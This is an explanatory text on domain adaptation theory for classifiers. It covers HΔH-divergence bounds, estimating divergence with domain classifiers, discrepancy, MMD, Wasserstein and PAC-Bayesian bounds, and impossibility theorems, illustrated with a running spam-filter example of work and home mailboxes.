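The source error on the right-hand side is the true error on work mail, not the training error. To replace it with the training error, the user has to add the sampling gap from the ordinary generalization bound. If she allows each of the two inequalities to fail with probability δ/2, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Without target labels, λ remains unknown.

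### What "for every h in H" gives the user

In the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, the bound holds for all classifiers in H at once. This is stronger than a theorem in which the bound holds with probability 1 − δ for a single classifier fixed in advance. The user can therefore train twenty filters, compare them on her data and keep whichever she likes. As long as the filter belongs to H, the bound applies to it, even though she chose it after seeing the samples.

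The guarantee covers only classifiers in H. If none of the twenty filters works well and the user adds new features until one does, she has changed H, which also changes the divergence, λ and the VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues explicitly stated their 2006 theorems for a fixed way of turning emails into features.

The bound holds for every h, but only for the pair of domains that the samples and λ belong to. If the user moves to a third mailbox, she needs a new unlabelled sample from it, and a good result for the second mailbox doesn't guarantee one for the third.

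### A large bound does not show a large error

If the upper bound is 0.9, the target error can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. It may be far below the bound, as it was for filter B.

The gap between the bound and the actual target error can be as large as the bound itself. Suppose the source user and the target user receive the same emails but disagree about whether each one is spam. The divergence is 0 because the emails are the same, and λ = 1 because any filter's errors for the two users add up to 1. A filter that is wrong about every email for the source user has a source error of 1, so the bound on its target error is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Its actual target error is 0, because the target user disagrees with the source user about every email.

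Blitzer and colleagues use reversed labels to point out that the source data can contain all the information needed for the target even when λ is large. A classifier trained on the source in the usual way will still do badly on the target. Someone who knew that the labels were reversed could invert the classifier's output, but the bound doesn't use that knowledge.

The divergence and λ measure how far the target error might be from the source error, in either direction. Swapping the domains in the proof gives ε_S(h) ≤ ε_T(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ, and the two inequalities together give

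|ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ.

Ben-David and colleagues prove this as a special case of a lemma about mixtures of source and target error. If a filter's source error is 0.30 and the right-hand side is 0.05, its target error lies between 0.25 and 0.35. If the right-hand side is 0.60, the target error can be anything from 0 to 0.90. So the proof can show that a filter will do badly on the target, but only when the source error is high and the other two terms are small. When the divergence is large, the user learns less about the target error and needs target labels or further assumptions to learn more.

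A user who gets a large bound therefore has no guarantee, which may be reason enough not to rely on the filter before testing it. But she can't conclude from the bound that the filter fails at home. The impossibility theorems address the separate question of whether a large divergence or a large λ makes failure possible in the worst case.

### Factors of two

The table applies each text's definition of the divergence to the rounding example, where the largest difference in the probability of a disagreement region is 0.02.

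| Text | Divergence | Value in the example | Amount added to the source error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues (2009) | Twice the largest difference | 0.04 | Half, 0.02 |
| Blitzer and colleagues | Twice the largest difference | 0.04 | Half, 0.02 |
| Redko and colleagues | Twice the largest difference | 0.04 | Half, 0.02 |
| Feng and Tian | The largest difference | 0.02 | All of it, 0.02 |

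Combining one text's definition of the divergence with another text's bound can make the bound false. If a student computes the divergence as Feng and Tian define it and then halves it, she adds only 0.01 to the source error. For the filter with threshold 70, this gives an upper limit of 0.09, but the filter's error at home is 0.10. The opposite mistake, doubling the difference and adding all of it, gives 0.12, which is a valid limit but looser than necessary.

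A student can check which convention a text uses by imagining two classifiers that always agree in the source and always disagree in the target, like the "prize" and "winner" filters. The divergence term in the bound should then equal 1, whatever the definition.

The same difference explains why two sources give different values for the discrepancy distance, which generalizes the divergence to other losses. For classification error, Redko and colleagues equate it with half the HΔH-divergence, while Feng and Tian equate it with the whole divergence. Both statements are correct under their own definitions. The name "total variation" is ambiguous in the same way, since Redko and colleagues also use it for the doubled distance d₁.

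## Choosing a divergence and computing the bound

To compute the central bound, the user has to estimate the HΔH-divergence from two collections of unlabelled email. The usual tool is a domain classifier, which is trained to tell source inputs from target inputs.

### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

Take equally many emails from each mailbox, and consider a rule that guesses "home" for every email in some region R and "work" for the rest. The rule is wrong about the work mail inside R and the home mail outside it. Each mailbox supplies half of the sample, so the rule's error is

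½[Pr_S(R) + 1 − Pr_T(R)] = ½[1 − (Pr_T(R) − Pr_S(R))].

The difference in probability is therefore 1 minus twice the error, and the region with the largest difference gives the smallest error, e. Since the divergence is twice the largest difference,

d̂_HΔH = 2(1 − 2e).

The divergence ranges from 0, when no rule does better than chance (e = ½), to 2, when some rule is always right (e = 0).

R must be a region where two classifiers from H disagree. When H contains only filters A and B from the first section, the domain classifier labels a message "home" if the filters disagree on it. They disagree on 7.45% of work mail and 29.2% of home mail, so the domain classifier's error is ½(0.0745 + 0.708) = 0.39125. Half the divergence is then 1 − 2(0.39125) = 0.2175, the value found earlier by subtraction.

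Unequal sample sizes can inflate the divergence. With nine work emails for every home email, a rule that always guesses "work" is wrong only 10% of the time, so the formula would give a divergence of 1.6 even if the mailboxes were identical. A user with unequal samples should compute the error rate on each mailbox separately and average the two.

The formula also requires that, for every region in the collection, the area outside it is in the collection too. Ben-David and colleagues state this condition in their lemma, but Redko and colleagues omit it. When it fails, as it does for filters that all flag scores above a threshold, the user should also find the smallest error with the guesses "home" and "work" swapped, and use the smaller of the two errors.

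A figure in the survey by Redko and colleagues can confuse students learning the method. It shows a linear and a nonlinear domain classifier on two pairs of domains, with a divergence value for each. These values are actually the classifiers' errors, as Redko and colleagues explain in the caption. For the pair that is easy to separate, they also give the divergence as zero in the main text, but an error of zero means a divergence of 2. They are right about the other pair, where a linear classifier can't separate the two domains and a nonlinear one does fairly well, so the divergence depends on which classifiers the user allows.

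### Why a trained classifier cannot show that domains are close

The formula uses the smallest error of any classifier in HΔH, but training may not find the classifier that achieves it. Suppose the best domain classifier has an error of 0.30, but the trained one has an error of 0.45. Half the divergence is then estimated as 0.10 instead of 0.40, and the resulting upper bound on the target error can be too low even if the other terms are correct.

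A domain classifier from HΔH that does well on emails it wasn't trained on shows that the divergence is large. If the classifier does badly, the mailboxes may be alike, or the training may have gone badly.

We can't rely on better training to fix this. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues pointed out that even approximating the smallest error of a linear classifier is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works on all data. They instead minimised a convex substitute for the error, and warned that the result doesn't give a valid upper bound on the target error.

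In their 2009 experiments, Ben-David and colleagues also took the domain classifier from H, although the theorem needs the best one in HΔH. This can make the computed bound too low even when training finds the best classifier in H. For example, the earlier "prize" and "winner" filters never disagree at work and always disagree at home. If H contains all linear filters that use these two words, the divergence is 2, but no linear rule separates the two mailboxes. The best linear rule misclassifies a quarter of the emails, which gives an estimated divergence of 1. The source error of the "winner" filter and λ are both 0, so the computed upper limit on the filter's home error is 0.5, even though it gets every home email wrong.

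The estimate is still useful for comparing domains or features. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues trained a tagger to label words by part of speech, using 100 sentences from the Wall Street Journal, and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They estimated the divergence from half a million unlabelled words from each domain, using three sets of features. The domain classifier's error in the table follows from their estimates.

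| Features | Estimated divergence | Domain classifier's error | Training loss | Tagging error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, about 3 million | 1.796 | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.253 |
| 200 random combinations | 0.223 | 0.444 | 0.254 | 0.561 |
| 200 from structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 0.447 | 0.07 | 0.216 |

The random combinations hide the difference between the domains almost as well as the learned ones, but they also hide information the tagger needs, and its error is more than twice as high. Ben-David and colleagues write in their discussion that the random combinations gave a much lower error than the original features, but their table shows the opposite.

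### A worked example

Suppose a filter has a source error of 0.05, H has VC dimension 10, and the best domain classifier in HΔH has error 0.3. Half the divergence is then 1 − 2(0.3) = 0.40. With δ = 0.05, natural logarithms and m′ unlabelled emails from each mailbox, the complexity term in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is 4√((20 ln(2m′) + ln 40)/m′).

| Unlabelled emails per mailbox | Source error | Half the divergence | Complexity term | Bound before adding λ |
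|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

With 10,000 emails the bound is vacuous, even though the filter is 95% accurate at work and H is a simple class. With a million, the bound is below 1 only if λ is less than 0.48, which the user can't check without labelled home emails. More unlabelled mail can't bring the bound below 0.45. The proof allows the constant 4 to be replaced with 2, which lowers the totals for 10,000 and a million emails to about 0.73 and 0.48.

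The example takes the source error of 0.05 as known. If that is the error on 10,000 training emails, the ordinary bound from the first section adds about 0.19 to it. If it is the error on 10,000 labelled work emails kept out of training, Hoeffding's inequality adds only about 0.01.

Real text has far more features. In their experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers with 1,600 features, which have VC dimension 1,601. They had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind of product. They acknowledged that they had much too little data to compute a meaningful bound. Instead, they plotted an approximation that left out the complexity term of the divergence because, they wrote, the unlabelled sample was large. With δ = 0.05, that term is between 9.0 and 9.7. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 98 million reviews of each kind of product.

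They also left out λ, which they considered negligible for reviews. Even so, when books or DVDs were the source and clothing was the target, the estimated distance alone was well above ½. The approximation still reproduced the pattern of the actual errors. More distant sources gave higher target errors, and the mixture of source and target data that minimised the approximate bound also had a low actual error. Such estimates can help a user choose between several old mailboxes to train on, even when the bound itself is useless.

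### The discrepancy distance

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replaced disagreement with an arbitrary loss L, so that the theory also covers regression. Their discrepancy distance is the largest difference between the domains in the average loss of one predictor in H measured against another:

disc_L(D_S, D_T) = max |E_S L(h(x), h′(x)) − E_T L(h(x), h′(x))|,

where the maximum runs over all pairs h, h′ in H. For classification error this is just half the HΔH-divergence, but their bound is different. Let h_S* and h_T* be the classifiers in H with the lowest source and target errors. Then

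ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T*) + ε_S(h, h_S*) + disc(D_S, D_T) + ε_S(h_S*, h_T*).

The proof uses the triangle inequality to move from h to h_S*, then to h_T*, then to the true target labels. The user can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled data, but the same pitfall applies as before. The lowest target error and the disagreement between h_S* and h_T* remain unknown, because finding h_T* requires target labels.

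This bound is at least as tight as the HΔH bound when the same classifier h* is best in both domains. The last term is then zero, and the remaining source term, ε_S(h, h*), can't exceed the sum of the source errors of h and h* in the HΔH bound. The new bound can be as little as a third of the HΔH bound. For filter A kept at work, it equals the true error, 0.034, while the HΔH bound is 0.102. Mansour and colleagues describe a similar case with a single hypothesis, but they reverse a condition. The HΔH bound exceeds three times the target error plus the discrepancy when the source error is larger than the target error, but they say it must be smaller.

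When the best source and target classifiers differ, the new bound can be worse. Filter A is better on work mail and filter B is better on home mail, and they disagree on 7.45% of work mail.

| Filter | HΔH bound | Bound of Mansour and colleagues | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.340 | 0.048 + 0 + 0.2175 + 0.0745 = 0.340 | 0.244 |
| B | 0.3465 | 0.048 + 0.0745 + 0.2175 + 0.0745 = 0.4145 | 0.048 |

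How hard the discrepancy is to compute depends on the loss. For squared loss and linear predictors whose weight vectors have length at most 1, it is four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the average of xxᵀ in the target and in the source. A computer can find this quickly for a moderate number of features. For classification error with linear classifiers, Mansour and colleagues suggest listing every way in which H can label the n sample points. Their upper bound on the running time grows as n^(2d) for d features, so 1,000 emails with ten features could take on the order of 10^60 steps.

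Squared loss violates the triangle inequality, so the bound above doesn't apply to it. For regularised methods such as kernel ridge regression, Mansour and colleagues instead compare two predictors trained with the same algorithm, one on the labelled source sample and the other on a labelled target sample. They prove that the two predictors' losses differ on every input by at most a constant times √(disc/μ), where μ is the regularisation strength. The theorem assumes that the target's labelling function belongs to H and agrees with the source's on the source sample. The user can't train the target predictor, however, and its error is still unknown.

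The proof of the HΔH bound needs only pairs of classifiers that include the trained classifier h, which the user knows. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a later refinement called the disparity discrepancy, which fixes h and searches only over the other classifier. It can't be larger than the HΔH divergence and often gives a tighter bound. The search is still difficult, and a poor search still underestimates the distance.

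### Maximum mean discrepancy and Wasserstein distance

These two distances avoid the search over classifiers by comparing averages of smooth functions.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k(x, x′), a measure of the similarity of two inputs. If X and X′ are independent draws from the source and Y and Y′ from the target, then

MMD² = E k(X, X′) − 2E k(X, Y) + E k(Y, Y′).

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between a function's source and target averages, over all functions whose norm, as defined by the kernel, is at most 1. A user can estimate it by averaging kernel similarities over pairs of emails, without training a model.

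The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the source distribution into the target distribution. By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, it is also the largest difference between the source and target averages of any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) lists a bound based on this dual form among the later extensions of the theory. Computing the distance exactly takes time roughly cubic in the sample size, and with many features an accurate estimate may need a very large sample.

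The two mailboxes show how such distances enter a bound. If we represent each email only by its kind, business or private, and assume covariate shift, then Filter A's error is a function with two values, 0.02 on business mail and 0.30 on private mail.

If business and private mail are at distance 1 from each other, the Wasserstein distance between the work and home mailboxes is 0.75, because 0.75 of the probability must move from business to private to turn the first into the second. A's error differs by 0.28 between the two kinds of mail, so the bound is 0.034 + 0.28 × 0.75 = 0.244, which equals the target error. A user who knows only that the error can't differ by more than 1 gets a bound of 0.034 + 0.75 = 0.784.

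For the MMD, let the kernel be 1 for two emails of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Then MMD² = 0.905 − 0.46 + 0.68 = 1.125, and the MMD is 1.06. A's error function has length √(0.02² + 0.30²) = 0.30, so the bound is 0.034 + 0.30 × 1.06 = 0.353. If the user knows only that the length is at most 1, the bound is 1.09, which is vacuous.

Both bounds depend on how smoothly the error varies with the input, which unlabelled data can't show. The smoothness assumption must also hold for the user's home mail, including kinds of email she has never labelled. Sharp decision boundaries are a particular problem for the MMD with the popular Gaussian kernel, because all the functions it covers are continuous, while the error of a single filter can jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary. Most published bounds based on these two distances also contain the joint error or a similar term.

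### Average disagreement in PAC-Bayesian bounds

PAC-Bayesian bounds limit the average error of classifiers drawn from a distribution ρ over H, so their divergence can average over pairs of classifiers instead of taking the worst pair.

Draw two classifiers from ρ. Let d be the probability that they disagree on an input, and s the probability that both are wrong. With two possible labels, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so the average error is ½d + s. This holds in each domain, which gives

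average target error ≤ average source error + ½|d_T − d_S| + |s_T − s_S|.

The user can estimate the disagreements d_S and d_T from unlabelled mail by drawing pairs of filters and counting how often they disagree. Estimating s_T, the shared mistakes at home, requires labels.

Suppose the user tosses a coin to choose between filters A and B for each email. The average source error is 0.03725, the disagreements are 0.03725 at work and 0.146 at home, and the probabilities of a shared mistake are 0.018625 at work and 0.073 at home. The bound is 0.03725 + 0.054375 + 0.054375 = 0.146, which equals the average target error. But more than a third of the bound comes from the unknown term, and it doesn't limit either filter's own error. The error of a majority vote of the classifiers in ρ is at most twice the average error.

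The same identity gives a bound with no unknown term if covariate shift holds and every kind of home mail also occurs at work. Let β be the largest ratio of target to source probability. Then s_T ≤ βs_S, so the average target error is at most ½d_T + βs_S. Private mail is 16 times as common at home as at work, so β = 16 and the bound is 0.073 + 16 × 0.018625 = 0.371. Without target labels, the bound is looser and depends on two assumptions, and unlabelled mail can't confirm covariate shift.

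| Measure | What it compares between the domains | Losses | Cost | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HΔH-divergence | How often two classifiers disagree, for the worst pair | Classification error | Hard to compute; a trained domain classifier can underestimate it | Joint error λ |
| Discrepancy | Average loss between two predictors, for the worst pair | Any for the distance; symmetric losses with the triangle inequality for the main bound | Eigenvalues for squared loss with linear predictors; hard for classification | Lowest target error, and disagreement between the best source and target classifiers |
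| MMD | Averages of functions of limited length under a kernel | Losses that are such functions of the input | Averages over pairs of examples | Whether the loss is smooth enough, and usually a joint error |
| Wasserstein distance | Averages of functions that change gradually | Losses that change gradually with the input | Roughly cubic in sample size | How fast the loss changes, and usually a joint error |
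| PAC-Bayesian disagreement | How often two randomly drawn classifiers disagree | Classification error | Draw pairs and count | Change in shared mistakes |

### Values for neural networks

Researchers have mostly used these bounds to design training methods. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) trains a network to learn features that make it hard for a classifier to tell the two domains apart, in order to reduce the divergence. *TAROT* (2025) derives an upper bound on the target error under small adversarial changes to the inputs and turns it into a training algorithm. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) combines an f-divergence, a distance based on the ratio of the two distributions, with a term for how sharply the training loss rises around the learned weights. Its bound still contains an unknown joint error, and it compares methods on VisDA-2017, a synthetic-to-real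 image benchmark, by their accuracy on the target.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, examined 25 published bounds to see whether they can certify a network. By their count, 22 contain a term that cannot be estimated, and none of the papers had computed its whole bound. Bounds based on the VC dimension are of no use for large networks, because the VC dimension grows faster than the number of parameters. Bounds that need a maximum over H have the same problem as the domain classifier, since an incomplete search gives a value that is too low.

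They therefore put four bounds into PAC-Bayesian form and computed them:

- **Additive.** The disagreement bound with the unknown change in shared mistakes, for which they used target labels.
- **Multiplicative.** The version with β and no unknown term.
- **MMD.** The source error plus the MMD, assuming covariate shift and a smooth loss.
- **Importance weighting.** The source error with the covariate-shift weights described earlier.

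All four bounds contain a penalty for how far training moves the network. The penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution over weights after training and a prior distribution fixed without the data used to evaluate the bound. In the importance-weighting bound, β multiplies this penalty. When the constant γ is ½, the bound is twice the weighted error plus 2β(KL + ln(1/δ))/m. With invented values of 0.05 for the weighted error, 500 for the KL divergence, 50,000 for m and 0.05 for δ, the bound is about 0.12 without a shift (β = 1) and about 0.32 with β = 11.

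A prior centred on random initial weights makes the KL divergence huge. Breitholtz and Johansson instead trained the network for one epoch on part of the source data and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then continued training on all the source data, for up to five epochs, and centred the final distribution on the new weights. They evaluated the bound only on source data they had not used to choose the prior.

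They used three networks (a version of LeNet-5, a fully connected network and ResNet50) and two tasks designed to satisfy covariate shift and overlap, with β about 11 in both:

- **Digits.** The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Images come from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M, the same digits blended with patches of photographs. In the source, MNIST-M supplies 1/12 of the zeros, 2/12 of the ones and so on, and the target gets the remaining images.
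- **Chest X-rays.** The task is to recognise images labelled "No Finding". The source combines the CheXpert collection with a fifth of another collection, ChestX-ray14, for a total of 246,072 images. The target is the other 89,696 ChestX-ray14 images.

All four bounds were above 1 on both tasks without the data-dependent prior, and some fell below 1 with it. In Breitholtz and Johansson's graphs, the additive bound is the tightest, closely followed by importance weighting. Only importance weighting is both tight and computable without target labels. The multiplicative bound was generally looser because it multiplies all shared mistakes by the largest weight. The MMD bound was loosened by a large distance between the source and target images, which training the classifier couldn't reduce.

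The importance-weighting bound for X-rays is less impressive than it looks because it depends on labelled images from the target's own collection. The target contains no CheXpert images, so these all get a weight of zero, while each of the 22,424 ChestX-ray14 images in the source gets a weight of about 11. The weighted source error is therefore the ordinary average error on those 22,424 images. The penalty is also about what it would be for a sample of that size, since 11 divided by 246,072 is about 1/22,424. Apart from the split for the prior, the bound is the ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound for 22,424 labelled images from the target. A hospital without labelled images of its own could not obtain this guarantee.

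Breitholtz and Johansson also made the calculation easier than it would be in practice by treating the importance weights as exactly known and not correcting the MMD for sampling error. Even so, evaluating a bound took at least 50 predictions per image. The guarantee covers a distribution over networks rather than the single network a hospital would install.

Overlap is the assumption most likely to fail in other settings. For example, photographs of house numbers and scans of handwritten digits, a standard pair in adaptation research, barely overlap in pixel space. Breitholtz and Johansson recommend the MMD bound for such cases, but its smoothness assumption can't be tested there, much like the assumption that λ is small.

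The bounds were also unreliable for deciding when to stop training. The network with the lowest bound was generally not the one with the lowest target error, because the KL penalty grew during training. Architectures with lower bounds did tend to have lower target errors, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider three networks on two tasks too few to recommend choosing a model this way.

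## Showing when adaptation is impossible

Each bound so far either contains a term that the user can't compute without labelling some of her home mail, or depends on an assumption about that mail. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Shai Ben-David, Tyler Lu, Teresa Luu and Dávid Pál proved that neither a cleverer learning method nor a better proof could remove this difficulty. They examined three conditions that people use to justify adaptation: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small joint error λ. They showed that covariate shift can't make up for the lack of either of the other two, however much data the learner has.

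### What counts as a learner and as success

In the 2010 paper, a domain adaptation learner is any function that takes a sample of labelled source examples and a sample of unlabelled target examples and returns a classifier. The classifier need not belong to H, and the learner can use unlimited computing time. The definition covers every method that doesn't use target labels, including reweighting, training a network on features that look alike in both domains, and methods not yet invented.

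A learner succeeds on a pair of domains if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the target error of its classifier exceeds the lowest target error in H by at most ε. A condition is sufficient for adaptation if a single learner succeeds on every pair of domains that meets it, with sample sizes that depend only on ε and δ. For a condition such as "small λ", Ben-David and colleagues also let the threshold for "small" depend on ε and δ.

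| Assumptions | Sufficient? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |

The positive result follows from the central bound. The best joint classifier has a source error of at most λ, so the classifier with the lowest source error does too. That classifier's target error is therefore at most 2λ plus half the divergence. If H has finite VC dimension, a learner that minimises the training error on work mail gets close to this bound with enough data. The argument doesn't use covariate shift, so the result doesn't need that assumption when the other two conditions hold.

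### Covariate shift with a small joint error

Suppose H consists of filters that flag an email as spam if it has fewer than t words, for some cut-off t. Every work email has 300 words, and the user marks all of them as spam. Every home email has 700 words, and she hasn't marked any.

If the home emails are spam, a filter with a cut-off of 1,000 makes no mistakes in either mailbox, and if they are legitimate, a filter with a cut-off of 500 makes none, so λ = 0 in both cases. Covariate shift also holds in both cases, because no email length occurs in both mailboxes and the user therefore can't label emails of the same length differently in each.

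In both cases, the learner receives the same 300-word emails labeled as spam and the same unlabeled 700-word emails. If its classifier flags 700-word emails, it gets all home mail wrong when that mail is legitimate, and if it doesn't, it gets all home mail wrong when that mail is spam. A learner that decides by tossing a coin is completely wrong half the time. More emails would not help, since they would all be copies of the ones the learner already has.

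This is consistent with the central bound because the divergence is at its maximum. The filters with cut-offs of 500 and 1,000 always agree at work and always disagree at home, so half the divergence is 1.

However, a large divergence doesn't always make adaptation impossible. If the home emails had 100 words instead of 700, half the divergence would still be 1, but any filter that flags 300-word emails also flags 100-word ones. A learner given that λ = 0 could then correctly label the home emails as spam.

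The general theorem has the same structure. For every ε > 0 there are a labelled source distribution and an unlabelled target distribution that defeat all learners. For every learner and every choice of sample sizes, some labelling of the target satisfies three conditions:

- λ is at most ε.
- Covariate shift holds.
- With probability at least ½, the learner's classifier has a target error of at least ½.

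The two distributions are fixed first and stay the same for every learner and sample size. Only the labelling may depend on the learner and sample size, and the proof needs just two candidate labellings.

The theorem also requires H to be rich enough that, on some set of inputs, its classifiers produce at least three different sets of flagged inputs, each contained in the next. The length filters meet this condition on emails of 300 and 700 words, since they can flag neither length, only the shorter, or both. A class containing only "flag everything" and "flag nothing" doesn't meet it. For that class a small λ is sufficient, because whichever filter is nearly always right at work must then also be nearly always right at home. Ben-David and colleagues note that the theorem also applies to broader classes, such as linear classifiers.

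### Covariate shift with a small divergence

Now suppose home emails have 100, 300, 500, 700, 900 or 1,100 words, and work emails have 200, 400, 600, 800, 1,000 or 1,200. The six lengths are equally common within each mailbox. The user marks all her work mail as legitimate.

Home and work lengths alternate, like the rounded spam scores in the proof of the central bound, so half the divergence is again the share of a single value, which is 1/6 here. The table compares two ways the user might label her home mail, using the filter that flags nothing.

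| Home mail | λ | Source error | Half the divergence | Upper limit on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spam | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| All legitimate | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

If all home mail is spam, the best joint filter flags only the 100-word emails. It makes no mistakes at work and misses five of the six home lengths, so λ = 5/6. Raising the cut-off to catch one more home length also flags one more work length, so the sum of the two errors stays the same. The bound is exact here.

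The home task is easy in itself, because one of two filters, "flag everything" or "flag nothing", is perfect, and H contains both. But the learner receives the same data in either case, so it can't determine which filter is correct.

To prove the theorem, let p be the fraction of home mail that the learner's classifier flags. The classifier's target error is 1 − p if all home mail is spam and p if none is. These two errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. This is true for every pair of samples the learner might receive, so the probabilities of an error of at least ½ under the two labellings add up to at least 1. At least one of these probabilities is therefore ½ or more, and the theorem uses the corresponding labelling.

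The figure of ½ can't be raised much, because a classifier that ignores the data and flags emails of 100, 300 and 500 words has a target error of exactly ½ under both labellings. The theorem shows that no learner can guarantee a lower error.

If each mailbox has k lengths instead of six, half the divergence is 1/k and λ is either 1 − 1/k or 0. With 1,000 lengths, half the divergence is 0.001, but λ could be 0.999. So even an arbitrarily small divergence gives no guarantee. In the example with rounded spam scores, the user treated scores of 61 and above as spam in both mailboxes. Covariate shift would also have allowed her to mark every even score as legitimate and every odd score as spam, which would have made λ equal to 1.

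The original paper gives different numbers. Ben-David and colleagues place the points a distance ξ apart and state that the divergence is ξ and λ is 1 − ξ. Their picture shows six points from each domain with ξ = 2/23, which would make the divergence about 0.09 and λ about 0.91. Counting the points gives a divergence of 1/3 under their definition, which includes the factor of two, and a λ of 5/6. Redko and colleagues' survey repeats the printed values. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because the divergence still approaches 0 and λ still approaches 1 as the points get closer together.

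The theorem holds for any class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. To see why, suppose we deal a large collection of distinct emails at random into a work pile and a home pile. No email is in both piles, so covariate shift allows any labels in the home pile. Because H has finite VC dimension, any two filters in H disagree about equally often in each pile if the piles are large enough, for the same reason that training error approximates true error. The divergence is then small, but the work labels don't determine the home labels.

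### Does overlap rescue covariate shift?

In both constructions, covariate shift holds only because the two domains have no inputs in common. Many authors therefore add the condition that every kind of target input must also occur in the source. Ben-David and colleagues reply that such examples can meet this condition by giving each missing input a tiny probability in the source.

Suppose one work email in a million has a length that also occurs at home, and the user marks it as she would at home. A sample of 10,000 work emails has about a 99% chance of containing no such email, which would leave the learner no better off than before. With many millions of work emails, it would see enough of them to learn the home labels. So adaptation is possible for any one pair of mailboxes with overlap, given enough data. But the overlap could be one in a billion or less, so no sample size is large enough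 for every pair. Overlap without a minimum is therefore not sufficient under the paper's definition. Setting a minimum helps, though Ben-David and Urner prove that the data needed can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs increases.

The same problem occurs in real data. When there are far more possible inputs than training examples, the same input rarely appears in both samples. Almost any labels the user gives her home mail are then consistent with covariate shift, so she can't use the two samples to check the assumption.

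### When reweighting helps and when it does harm

Reweighting is the most common way to use unlabelled target data, and two examples from the 2010 paper show how it can succeed or fail. Suppose work emails have up to 1,000 words, with all lengths equally common. The user marks emails of under 700 words as spam, those of 700 to 900 words as legitimate, and longer ones as spam. All her home emails have between 900 and 1,000 words.

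A learner that uses only work mail chooses the cut-off of 700, which misclassifies only the emails of over 900 words, a tenth of the total. Flagging everything would misclassify a fifth. A learner that reweights the work mail to resemble home mail puts all the weight on the emails of over 900 words. These are all spam, so it chooses to flag everything.

| Home mail | λ | Target error of the cut-off of 700 | Target error after reweighting | Does covariate shift hold? |
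|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spam | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| All legitimate | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Half the divergence is 0.9 in both cases, and the learner again sees the same data. Reweighting reduces the target error from 1 to 0 if the home mail is spam, but raises it from 0 to 1 if the mail is legitimate. A cautious learner could choose a cut-off of 950 and misclassify exactly half of the home mail in either case.

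The survey by Redko and colleagues has a misprint in the example in which reweighting fails. It gives every target input the label 1, as in the example in which reweighting succeeds. The two examples would then be identical, and the filter trained on work mail would have a target error of 1. The label should be 0, as it is in the original paper. The survey correctly gives the filter's error as 0 and λ as the smaller of the two values, which is possible only with that label.

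With the label corrected, covariate shift does not hold, because the user marks emails of over 900 words as spam at work but as legitimate at home. Redko and colleagues introduce both examples as satisfying the standard assumptions of domain adaptation, so a student could wrongly conclude that this one refutes reweighting under covariate shift. The weighted source error equals the target error if covariate shift holds, every kind of home mail also occurs at work, and the user knows the correct weights, which is why reweighting recovered the exact home errors of filters A and B earlier.

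Ben-David and colleagues restore covariate shift in their proof by separating the inputs. Suppose work emails of over 900 words always have an even number of words and home emails always have an odd number. No length now occurs in both mailboxes, so the home mail can be all spam or all legitimate without violating covariate shift. A method that chooses weights to minimize the divergence still puts the weight on the long work emails, since these are the nearest match. It again flags all the home mail as spam, and is wrong about every email if they are all legitimate.

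This version is more troubling than the example with 300-word and 700-word emails, where the learner had to guess about a length far from any it had seen labelled. Here a tenth of the work mail is labelled emails within a word or two of the home emails in length, and the theorem still applies.

### Why nobody can estimate λ without target labels

λ is non-estimable because its definition includes the target error, but that alone doesn't prove that it can't be inferred indirectly from other data. The alternating lengths provide the proof. With six lengths in each mailbox, λ is 5/6 if the home mail is spam and 0 if it is legitimate, and the data are the same. Any estimate computed from those data is the same in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 5/12 in one of them. With more lengths, the unavoidable error approaches ½.

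Labelled work mail does give a lower limit on λ, which can't be smaller than the lowest source error in H. If the best filter in H gets 10% of work mail wrong, λ is at least 0.10. But a filter that makes no errors on work mail doesn't show that λ is small, because "flag nothing" made none in both cases. A better domain classifier doesn't help either, since it compares only inputs.

If the user labels a random sample of her home mail, she can estimate λ by estimating the home error of each filter in H, adding its work error and taking the smallest sum. Suppose that H contains only filters A and B, whose work errors she knows. With 1,000 labelled home emails, both estimates of home error are within 0.047 of the true values with probability at least 95%, by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. Her estimate of λ is then also within 0.047 of its true value, 0.0885. For a larger class, she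 would use a bound based on the VC dimension.

Redko and colleagues also summarise a 2019 paper by Redko and co-authors, the first to analyse how to estimate λ consistently from some labelled target data, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. It treats the source and target labelling functions as probability distributions and represents the ideal joint classifier as their barycentre, a kind of average of distributions, so there is no need to choose a hypothesis class H beforehand. But the λ in the central bound depends on H, so anyone committed to a particular class still needs the smallest sum within that class.

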